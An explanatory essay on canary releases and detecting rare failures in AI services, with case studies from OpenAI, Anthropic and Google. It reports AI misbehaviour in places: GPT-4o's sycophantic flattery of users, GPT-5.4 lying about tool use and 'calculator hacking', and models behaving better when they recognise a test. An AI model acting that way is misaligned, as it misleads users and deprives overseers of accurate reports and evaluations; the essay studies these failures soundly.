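An automated detector can check every output, which avoids the hundredfold loss. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The old version never produces the severe failure, so all its flags are false, and its flag rate is 0.001. The new version's flag rate is

0.001 × (1 − *p*) + 0.9 × *p* = 0.001000899

The fault adds only 0.899 flags per million requests. For 5% false alarms and 95% power, the comparison formula gives

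*n* ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.001 / 0.000000899² ≈ 13.4 billion

The canary would need 367 years to serve that many requests, and the entire service would need 3.7 years. These figures assume the operator knows the false positive rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a fresh baseline of equal size, each group needs about 27 billion requests.

Detection takes this many requests because the number of false flags varies at random. Over 13.4 billion requests, the classifier produces about 13.4 million false flags, with a standard deviation of about 3,700. The fault adds about 12,000 real ones, just enough to distinguish from that variation. In the one-day canary, the classifier produces about 100 false flags, with a standard deviation of about 10, and the fault adds an average of 0.09 real ones.

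Even 13 billion is optimistic, because the false positive rate depends on the outputs as well as on the classifier. A new version that writes slightly longer answers may trigger more false flags. An increase from 1,000 to 1,001 per million harmless outputs would look the same as the severe fault, no matter how much traffic was tested. In October 2025, OpenAI similarly warned that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports.

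### Reading every flag

If people read every flag, they can separate the real failures from the false ones, and a single real failure is enough to reject the release. The canary then needs only enough traffic for a 95% chance that the classifier flags at least one, which is

*n* = 3 / (0.9 × *p*) ≈ 3.3 million

This takes 33 days in the running example, compared with 30 for a perfect detector. The canary produces about 3,300 flags in that time, of which an average of three are real failures. Staff read about 100 flags a day, which takes a little over three hours at two minutes each.

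The next table compares the two approaches for the same classifier, with the canary serving 100,000 requests a day.

| Failure rate | Exposures to compare flag rates | Time | Exposures if people read every flag | Time | Flags to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 19,000 | 4.5 hours | 3,300 | 48 minutes | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 million | 14 days | 33,000 | 8 hours | 36 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 135 million | 3.7 years | 333,000 | 3.3 days | 336 |
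| 1 in 1 million | 13.4 billion | 367 years | 3.3 million | 33 days | 3,300 |

Comparing flag rates is practical when real failures are not much rarer than false positives. For a one-in-a-million failure, a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million would reduce the requirement from 13.4 billion exposures to about 19 million. The canary would still need 190 days to collect that many, but the entire service would need only two. A good rule check can have a false positive rate that low, but a classifier for a subtle kind of harm probably can't. Comparing rates also doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations.

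Reading every flag is practical when there are few enough flags, privacy rules allow it, and a reader can recognise the harm from the text. At full traffic, the same classifier would produce 10,000 false flags a day, which would take over 300 hours to read. The work is also tedious, since only about one flag in 1,100 is real.

Frequent false flags can also cause reviewers to miss real failures. Google reports that engineers on its Bigtable storage service once had to sort through so many alerts that they often missed problems affecting users. If tired reviewers recognise only 80% of the real failures, the canary needs 4.2 million exposures instead of 3.3 million.

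A second model can grade the flags before people read them. If this grader keeps 90% of the real flags and rejects 95% of the false ones, people have only about 185 flags to read, but the canary now needs 3.7 million exposures. This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, which the experiment with 27 independently written programs gives us reason to doubt.

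The operator also has to measure the classifier's sensitivity, usually on invented examples because real failures are rare. If the classifier catches 90 out of 100 examples, its sensitivity to examples of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. It could be much lower for the failures the new version actually produces.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company believed that the changes together weakened the main reward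 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared test sets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, much like a canary, and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Those users seemed to like the new model.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI chose the favourable metrics over the testers' impressions and released the update.

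The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably have made the decision worse. When a test is designed to detect a fall in approval but the fault raises approval, the test's power is below its false alarm rate and shrinks towards zero as traffic grows. Thumbs ratings were also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had just used them to train it. The testers' unease was weaker evidence, but it was the only signal OpenAI describes that correctly indicated a problem.

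OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase where users could give direct feedback. The sycophancy evaluations should catch a repeat of this failure. Direct feedback and more attention to testers' impressions may help catch behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

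### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first appeared on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

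Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. During this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

The second bug was a configuration error introduced on 25 August. It occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or put obvious syntax errors into code. The third came from new code for choosing the next word, which exposed a fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips that could make the system discard the most likely word. The same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

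Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and deploying changes to small canary groups first. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, as they would be again in March 2026. The company began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug first appeared, and finished the rollout to all platforms two weeks later. In *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

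Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay:

- Its evaluations did not capture the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.
- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce.
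- The symptoms and rates differed between platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI, so the reports did not point to a single cause.
- The company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change.

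A noisy detector can hide even a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Suppose a grader flags 5% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones. The fault then raises the overall flag rate from 5% to 5.04%, and detecting this takes more than three million requests even if the operator knows the 5% exactly. If the operator compares answers from the two types of server instead, about 600 from each are enough. Pooling all requests dilutes the fault's effect, which is also why a service-wide error rate hides a canary's errors.

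Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. The character test would probably have caught the second bug quickly, because software can easily detect Thai characters in an answer to an English question.

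Mike Hearn, a commenter on InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticises the apparent absence of unit tests and the plan to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is reasonable for the compiler fault, because a unit test can compare the list of most likely words with the exact answer, which avoids the noise of judging whole responses. But the fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a simple test might have missed it too.

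Even at its smallest, the routing bug affected a share of Sonnet 4 requests 8,000 times as large as the share affected by the severe fault in the running example. GPT-4o's sycophancy was obvious within days of release. Canary size was therefore not the main obstacle to detecting either failure. A silent failure that affects one request in a million would be much harder to find.

### Time to detection

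Bajaj studied how 50 production failures came to light. Of these, 36 come from public records, such as court documents, regulatory filings and company postmortems. The other 14 are composites Bajaj built from anonymised company experience, and they do not count towards the main result. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning no alert fired and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

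The median time to detection was 72 hours, so a one-day canary would have ended before anyone detected at least half of the incidents. Infrastructure failures had a median of two hours, and none of the public infrastructure cases was silent. Failures of the evaluation system itself, all of them silent, had a median of 720 hours (30 days). Bajaj does not report a median for silent failures as a group.

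These figures are only a rough guide. The 30-day median comes from five incidents, and Bajaj's scheme defines all evaluation failures as silent. Excluding evaluation failures lowers the silent share to 14 out of 31 incidents, or 45%. Even if all 36 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for their silent share would run from 37% to 68%.

The labels marking incidents as silent are also uncertain. A second engineer independently agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all 20 incidents checked, but the check did not cover whether the failures were silent. Bajaj describes silent failures as taking weeks or months to discover, yet eight of the 13 safety and compliance incidents were silent and the median time to discovery for that group was 72 hours. At least two of the eight must therefore have been discovered within three days.

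The selection of incidents is a more serious problem. Incidents that reach a court or regulator are unusually severe, and the collection cannot include failures that nobody has discovered. Silent failures therefore probably last longer than these figures suggest.

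## Failures that more canary traffic does not reveal

The waiting times so far assume that requests fail independently and are a fair sample of the traffic the new version will receive after release. If either assumption is false, running the canary thirty times as long may reveal almost nothing more about the failure.

### Failures that cluster in users

Many failures depend on who is using the service. A coding agent might delete files only on computers with an unusual folder layout, but do so every time it runs on one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives other reasons why failures cluster. Successive inputs tend to be similar, so they can stay for some time in a region that the software handles badly. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely.

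Suppose the canary's 100,000 requests come from 5,000 users who send 20 each. If the fault affects one user in a million and makes all of that user's requests fail, the failure rate per request is still one in a million. But the canary has only 5,000 chances to include an affected user, so the chance of seeing the failure is 0.5%, compared with 9.5% if requests failed independently. After a day with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/5,000 on the share of users affected. At full traffic, that limit corresponds to 6,000 failed requests a day, compared with 300 if requests failed independently.

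Most failures lie somewhere between complete independence and complete clustering. The design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965, is the factor by which clustering shrinks a sample. *GYROval* (2026), which applies it to tests of language models, gives the formula

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average number of exposures per user and ρ is the correlation between two exposures of the same user. For a rare failure, ρ is roughly the probability that one request from a user fails, given that another request from that user has failed. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective number of exposures.

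| ρ | Design effect in one day | Effective exposures in one day | Chance of seeing the failure in one day | Chance in 30 days with the same users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 51,000 | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 9,500 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last column shows why a longer canary may not help. A 30-day canary receives three million requests, but if they all come from the same 5,000 people, the effective number of exposures cannot exceed 5,000/ρ.

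The formula assumes that users are about equally active, so it understates the loss if a few heavy users send most of the requests. It also describes the variance of an average, and it underestimates the chance of seeing at least one failure by up to about a fifth in the one-day canary above.

Requests can also cluster by server. In a typical Kayenta setup with three canary instances, each instance would serve about 33,000 of the 100,000 requests. Even a correlation of 0.001 between requests on the same instance gives a design effect of 34, which leaves about 2,900 effective exposures. The usual corrections for clustering are also unreliable with so few clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, and puts the real false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are only 11 to 20.

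### Estimating the correlation

When a canary contains failures, the operator can estimate the effect of clustering from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which includes the products of the deviations from the mean for each pair of results in the same cluster. The result is a "sliding scale" between treating every result as independent and treating each cluster as one observation. But if no exposure failed, every deviation is zero and so is the standard error. A clean canary therefore provides no information about ρ, and the operator has to assume a value or take one from past incidents.

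A dental study shows how much that assumption can matter. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) pooled three trials in which 2,424 young children received 10,249 fluoride treatments. Staff contacted parents after each treatment and found no harm that the investigators attributed to the varnish. The data could not show whether a child who reacted once would react again, so the researchers calculated the upper limit on the rate of harm under different correlations between reactions in the same child. The limit was 0.035% with no correlation, 0.092% with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.148% if a child reacted either every time or never.

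These limits match a sample of 8,548 treatments, the number after which staff reached a parent, rather than the full 10,249. The smaller sample is the right one to use because a treatment that nobody followed up could not have revealed a reaction. A canary operator should likewise exclude from the sample any requests that the detector never checked.

The operator also has to record which user sent each request. *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use* surveyed students from ten institutions in Pakistan but did not record which institution each student attended, so it could not estimate ρ, the correlation between students at the same institution. It could only calculate that the standard errors should be 16% larger if ρ were 0.01 and 31% larger if ρ were 0.02.

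### Conditions that never occur during the canary

Some failures need a trigger, such as a rare setting or a particular date. Let *c* be the share of canary exposures in which the trigger is present, and *r* the probability of a failure when it is. The chance of seeing at least one failure is then

1 − (1 − *cr*)ⁿ

If the trigger never occurs during the canary, *c* is zero, and so is the chance of detecting the failure, whatever the values of *n* and *r*. A fault that would destroy every customer's data on 1 January cannot show up in a canary that runs in June, even if the canary serves a billion requests.

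The rule of three holds only for the kind of traffic that the canary received. Suppose the operator leaves out customers with an old version of the mobile app, who send 2% of requests. The canary could then show no failures even if the new version would fail on every one of those requests, or 200,000 a day.

Full load is another condition that a small canary cannot create. If a new version makes five database calls per request instead of one, a 1% canary raises the load on the database by only 4%, which nobody is likely to notice. After full release the load is five times as high, and the database may fail. Running the canary for a month would not reveal the problem, because the load depends on the canary's share of traffic, not its duration.

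Google advises that a canary for long-running work, such as video encoding, should last at least as long as one unit of work. If an AI agent takes three days to finish a task, a one-day canary can't reveal failures that occur after the first day.

A new version may also change after it passes its tests. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends preventing an agent from modifying itself during a canary, because otherwise the operator would be monitoring a different version from the one that passed the earlier tests. If the agent has to adapt, each resulting version should count as a new candidate, unless a separately justified procedure covers the learning.

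### Harm that appears after the canary ends

Sometimes the trigger occurs during the canary but the evidence arrives too late. Suppose that users report a severe failure after three days on average, with delays that follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long). By the end of a one-day canary, they will have reported only about 15% of the failures that occurred during it, and the chance of learning about the one-in-a-million failure falls from 9.5% to 1.5%. If the operator stops the canary but waits another week before promoting the version, the share of reported failures rises to 92% and the chance of learning about the failure rises to 8.8%. The extra week requires no canary traffic, but the operator needs a record of which users had the new version.

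In the fluoride trials, the parents of ten children reported an allergy to the varnish after the official follow-up period had ended. Six later said their child was not allergic. One mother described blisters and difficulty swallowing after her child's last two treatments, but she reported them six months after the latest treatment and had mentioned no problem when staff called within a week of each. Garcia and colleagues did not count this as an adverse event under the trial's definition, though the trial's investigator reported it to the US Food and Drug Administration. Each late report is weak evidence, but a fixed follow-up window would exclude these reports even if they were all correct.

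The same delay affects models that an operator retrains regularly. In fraud detection, for example, the operator may learn the correct answer only weeks after the prediction. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that an operator can compare accuracy only on predictions whose answers have arrived. If answers take 14 days, the operator has nothing to compare after running a canary for 14 days. The data may also have shifted by the time the answers arrive, so the comparison may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

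Waiting for a canary to finish can also worsen results. Sadeghian and colleagues tested their policy, which puts every retrained model through a two-stage canary, on 13 data streams. When they counted retraining as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary and its rollbacks improved the overall result on 11 of the streams. However, their measure weights all wrong predictions equally, so the finding has little bearing on rare, catastrophic failures.

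### A bug that needed an idle hour

Anthropic's April 2026 report describes a failure whose trigger almost never occurs in ordinary testing. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see on later turns why it made earlier edits. To make successive requests cheaper and faster, Anthropic caches recent conversations and drops them from the cache after a period of inactivity.

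On 26 March the company released a change to reduce the time and cost of resuming an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, its conversation was no longer in the cache and the servers had to process it all again. The new code was supposed to reduce that work by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it kept deleting old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost.

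In affected sessions, the model became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. The constant deletions also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes led some users to report that their usage limits ran out too quickly.

Anthropic missed the bug in code reviews, automated tests and its own use of the program. A test that opens a session, completes a task and closes the session cannot find this bug, however often it runs. A canary that returned its first result after 45 minutes, as Kayenta can, could not by then have included a session that started on the new version and sat idle for an hour.

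Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One involved message queues and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displays the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see the problem even when they tested the public builds. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and did not restore it until 7 April, so for most of the time the bug was live, users had another reason to complain that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

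InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found a decline in the depth of reasoning. The files alone could not separate the causes of the decline, but the finding suggests that complete session logs contain evidence that short tests lack.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build, which should reduce the masking. It also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could trade off against intelligence, but these might not have covered this change, which the company regarded as an efficiency improvement. A soak period would have helped only if somebody had compared resumed sessions with other sessions.

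Code review can find a bug without triggering it. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty changes, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic already knew the changes contained a bug and does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on changes without bugs.

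### A dormant code path at Google Cloud

A much larger failure followed from a rollout that had shown no problems. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from the affected customer Ventrata, reprints Google's incident report. Before Google Cloud answers a request, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within quota. Service Control has a separate deployment and database in each region.

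On 29 May 2025 Google added a feature for extra quota checks to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code contained a serious mistake that would take effect only after a particular kind of policy change. No such change occurred during the rollout, so Service Control handled each region's traffic normally. In the formula above, *c* was zero even though *n* was very large.

Two weeks later, on 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, somebody inserted a policy change that contained unintended blank fields. Google replicates quota data around the world almost instantly, so every region had the new policy within seconds. When Service Control read the policy, it tried to use a value that did not exist, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The regional rollout gave no protection because every region already had the faulty code and received the triggering data at nearly the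 same time.

Engineers began investigating within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. They used the feature's "red button" to switch off the faulty path, and finished doing so everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions recovered, but in the largest ones so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. The us-central1 region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. According to Google (2025), the incident affected Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Meet and other Workspace products, and lasted about five hours.

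In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025), the engineer Lorin Hochstein notes that nothing triggered the faulty code during the rollout. Google concludes in its report that a feature flag, which would have let the company switch on the new checks gradually, would have exposed the problem in staging. Hochstein questions this because the fault did not appear in production until two weeks after release. The flag would have helped only if switching it on had led somebody to test the faulty path with a policy that triggered the fault. His doubt seems justified, since a flag that limits who runs the code does not supply the data that makes it fail.

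If Google had run a canary on the policy change, it would have had excellent power to detect the fault, because the program crashed every time it read the blank fields. Releasing the policy to one region first would have revealed the fault almost immediately. Google promised to roll out such data gradually in future, with enough time between steps to detect problems.

A similar failure affected Google's AI models in February 2026. Google Cloud (2026) attributes an outage of nearly two hours to a configuration change in the safety filter that supports all Gemini models. With the new configuration, certain requests led to filter failures and a loss of capacity, and customers received overload errors. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the old configuration.

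### Choosing who gets the canary

The simplest remedy for clustering is to include more users. If the operator assigns each request to the canary at random, the running example's 100,000 requests come from about 91,000 of the service's 500,000 daily users, most of whom contribute one request each. For a fault that ruins every request from one user in a million, random assignment raises the chance of detection in one day from 0.5% to 8.7%.

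Routing each request separately splits conversations between versions. After a canary request, the user's next message has a 99% chance of going to the old version, so a session is very unlikely to stay on the new version long enough to reveal something like the Claude Code bug. Google warns that a canary's answer can alter a client's next request, which may then go to the control and change its behaviour. A complaint about the whole conversation would be hard to attribute to either version.

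Assigning by user keeps conversations intact, and the operator can recover some of the lost power by choosing 5,000 new users every day. Over 30 days, this has a 14% chance of finding the fault that affects one user in a million, compared with 0.5% for a fixed group. No user would then stay on the new version for more than a day, so it makes sense to keep part of the canary fixed and rotate the rest. For a service that stores nothing between requests, random assignment by request is better.

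An operator who suspects that a particular group is at risk can also give it a larger share of the canary. Suppose 0.1% of requests are in Icelandic, and the new version fails on one in 1,000 of those requests and on no others. The overall failure rate is again one in a million. An ordinary 1% canary receives 100 Icelandic requests a day and has a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure. If half of all Icelandic traffic goes to the canary, it receives 5,000 Icelandic requests a day and the chance rises to 99.3%, although the canary grows by only 5%.

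This is called stratified sampling, and here it saves a month of waiting. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a related procedure that checks a new version separately on each slice of prompts before the canary and then routes traffic slice by slice. The main limitation is that somebody has to choose the right slices. Oversampling Icelandic does not help detect a fault that depends on session length or on an attribute the service does not record.

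Oversampling also places more of the risk on a small group. If the canary ran for the whole day, Icelandic users would experience five failures on average instead of 0.1, though the operator should roll back after the first. The group may also be too small. At 20 requests per user, Iceland has only 500 users a day, so if failures cluster by user, half of their traffic provides about 250 effective exposures. To estimate the overall failure rate, the operator must weight each group by its real share of traffic.

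### Running through a full week

People use many services differently at weekends. *SQR* (2018) describes LinkedIn's system for expanding experiments, which therefore requires a week at the stage where the comparison has the most statistical power before it recommends whether to continue. A week of data covers a more representative set of users and uses and reduces random variation.

Running a canary for a week is good advice for ordinary metrics, but a week includes the last day of the month only about 23% of the time and a particular date in the year about 2% of the time. An operator could instead run one machine on a simulated clock to test month-ends, leap days and clock changes in advance. This takes minutes, and one test is enough to detect a fault that always occurs on a given date.

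### Staging configuration and data

A configuration or data change that can break the service needs its own canary. Otherwise, as at Google, the canary tests new code with old data, and the operator then releases the new data everywhere without a test. A service with 20 independent on/off settings has over a million combinations, and a canary of new code normally covers only the one in use.

Hochstein wonders whether rolling out data in stages could cause new problems, including a future Google outage caused by inconsistent data across regions. For example, if a customer's quota falls in one region before the others, the customer might exceed it by sending requests elsewhere. Some changes, such as blocking an attacker, may also be too urgent to stage. A reasonable compromise is to stage changes by default and allow exceptions for emergencies, even though a rushed change is more likely to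 contain a mistake.

Staging doesn't shorten the wait for a one-in-a-million failure either. It works well for faults like Google's because they cause a failure almost every time the trigger is present.

### Exercising dormant paths

An operator can also create the trigger deliberately, for example by inserting a policy with blank fields in a test region or by leaving an agent session idle for 61 minutes. If the fault always follows the trigger, one attempt will reveal a fault that more canary traffic would not. Replaying recorded requests can cover more inputs, but it will not create a condition that has never occurred.

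Google's workbook explains that artificial traffic can reach most of the code but is poor at reproducing the states of a live system, such as full caches and half-finished sessions. Some code paths are also dangerous to test. Artificial orders in a billing system could make card companies charge real customers, and if the operator blocks those calls, the test no longer covers the code that makes them.

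Even a test on the real system covers only the system's state at the time of the test. On 14 October 2026, staff at a Google data centre in Britain ran a quarterly load test on the backup generators. The test revealed some problems, and the staff disconnected one of the site's two power feeds to make repairs. On 20 October, a cable fault cut off the other feed. The generators' controller measured voltage on the disconnected line, which was still live up to the open breaker, so it treated the site as powered and never sent the command to start. The data halls lost power when the batteries ran out. The main disruption to customers lasted just over six hours. Google Cloud has since corrected the controller so that it also checks the position of the breaker, and has repeated the generator tests with a real transfer of the full critical load.

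## Gaining evidence about rare failures without exposing users

A canary is small because every request it serves puts a user at risk. An operator can test the new version on far more requests by never showing users its answers. With shadow traffic, the new version receives a copy of each live request, but users see only the old version's answers. With replay, the new version answers requests that the operator recorded earlier.

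### More exposures at no risk to users

If the service in the running example shadows all its traffic, the new version handles 10 million requests a day instead of 100,000. The operator can then collect the three million requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million failure in 7.2 hours instead of 30 days. An average of three failures still occur, but no user receives them. Shadowing requires more computing, because both versions must answer every request during the test.

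An operator with enough hardware can replay a month of recorded traffic in a day, repeat the same test after a fix, and choose which requests to include. Choosing requests from many users helps when failures are concentrated in particular users. A canary with 5,000 users had a 0.5% chance of including anyone affected by a fault that occurs for one user in a million. Replaying one request from each of the service's 500,000 daily users raises that chance to 39%, with only five times as many requests as the canary.

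Both methods still need a detector, but it can't rely on user ratings or complaints because users never receive the answers. Reading the flagged outputs can also take longer than collecting the full set. With a classifier that wrongly flags one output in 1,000, a full shadow run collects the necessary 3.3 million outputs in eight hours, but people need 110 hours to read the 3,300 flagged outputs. If each request has one correct answer, as a tax calculation does, software can compare the two versions' outputs and report only the differences. This works poorly for a language model because the wording of its answers varies from run to run.

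Actions taken by the model are a more serious difficulty. If a shadow copy of a bank's support agent reissues a card, the customer gets a real new card, so the operator has to block such actions or fake their results. Everything the agent does afterwards depends on the faked result. Shadow traffic also adds load to any database that both versions use. The extra load can reveal an overload that a 1% canary would miss, but it can also slow the service for real users.

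### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published a detailed test of replay, which it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises the method, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the full account in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to each message and discard the rest.
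2. Have the new model write the next answer, in an environment as close to the real service as possible.
3. Search these answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, then measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

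The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business customers, programmatic use and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those kinds of traffic.

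The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, fabricated facts and false claims about using tools. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for earlier releases. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Predicting changes in rates is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among types of disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three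 of the six errors from the difficult prompts were for extremist content, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not predict any change. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
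|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it were searching. This was 21 times as common as forecast, and the forecast also had the direction of the change wrong.

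Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight. Operators most want to know about these changes, but they can't tell before release which categories will have them.

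The comparison with the difficult prompts is also weaker evidence than it would be if all the forecasts had been fixed before the team saw the outcomes. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4, then revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. The team did not examine the outcomes until 21 April. The original forecasts of the rates were not significantly better than those derived from the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The final version was better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but it includes corrections made after the team had seen the outcomes.

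To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real behaviour. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from the simulated environment rather than a change in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the cause was a difference between its software for generating answers and the software used in production, which it has since addressed. The 21-fold error therefore looks fixable, although a later release would have to confirm that.

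### The rarest failures the simulation can find

The team also predicted that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and its audit found none. The team assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. A failure with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new kinds of failure, the total chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

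This threshold is one conversation in 35,000, or 29 times the one-in-a-million failure rate in the running example. A failure that rare would appear only 0.7 times on average in the 700,000 conversations, far short of the ten instances that the team assumed its audit would notice. The threshold also depends on the audit always noticing a failure that appears ten times. The main evidence that it would is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which the audit would have found before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is encouraging but limited evidence that the audit would notice subtler failures.

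OpenAI puts the limit of the simulation itself at about one message in 200,000. The running example's failure has an 18% chance of appearing in 200,000 replayed requests, about twice its chance in the one-day canary, and the replay would harm no one. Replaying three million requests would raise the chance to 95%. The limit therefore depends mainly on how many conversations are replayed, and a developer with enough traffic and computing power could lower it.

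Replay also has the advantage of being harder to recognise as a test than invented tasks are, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the tasks in each traditional test suite.

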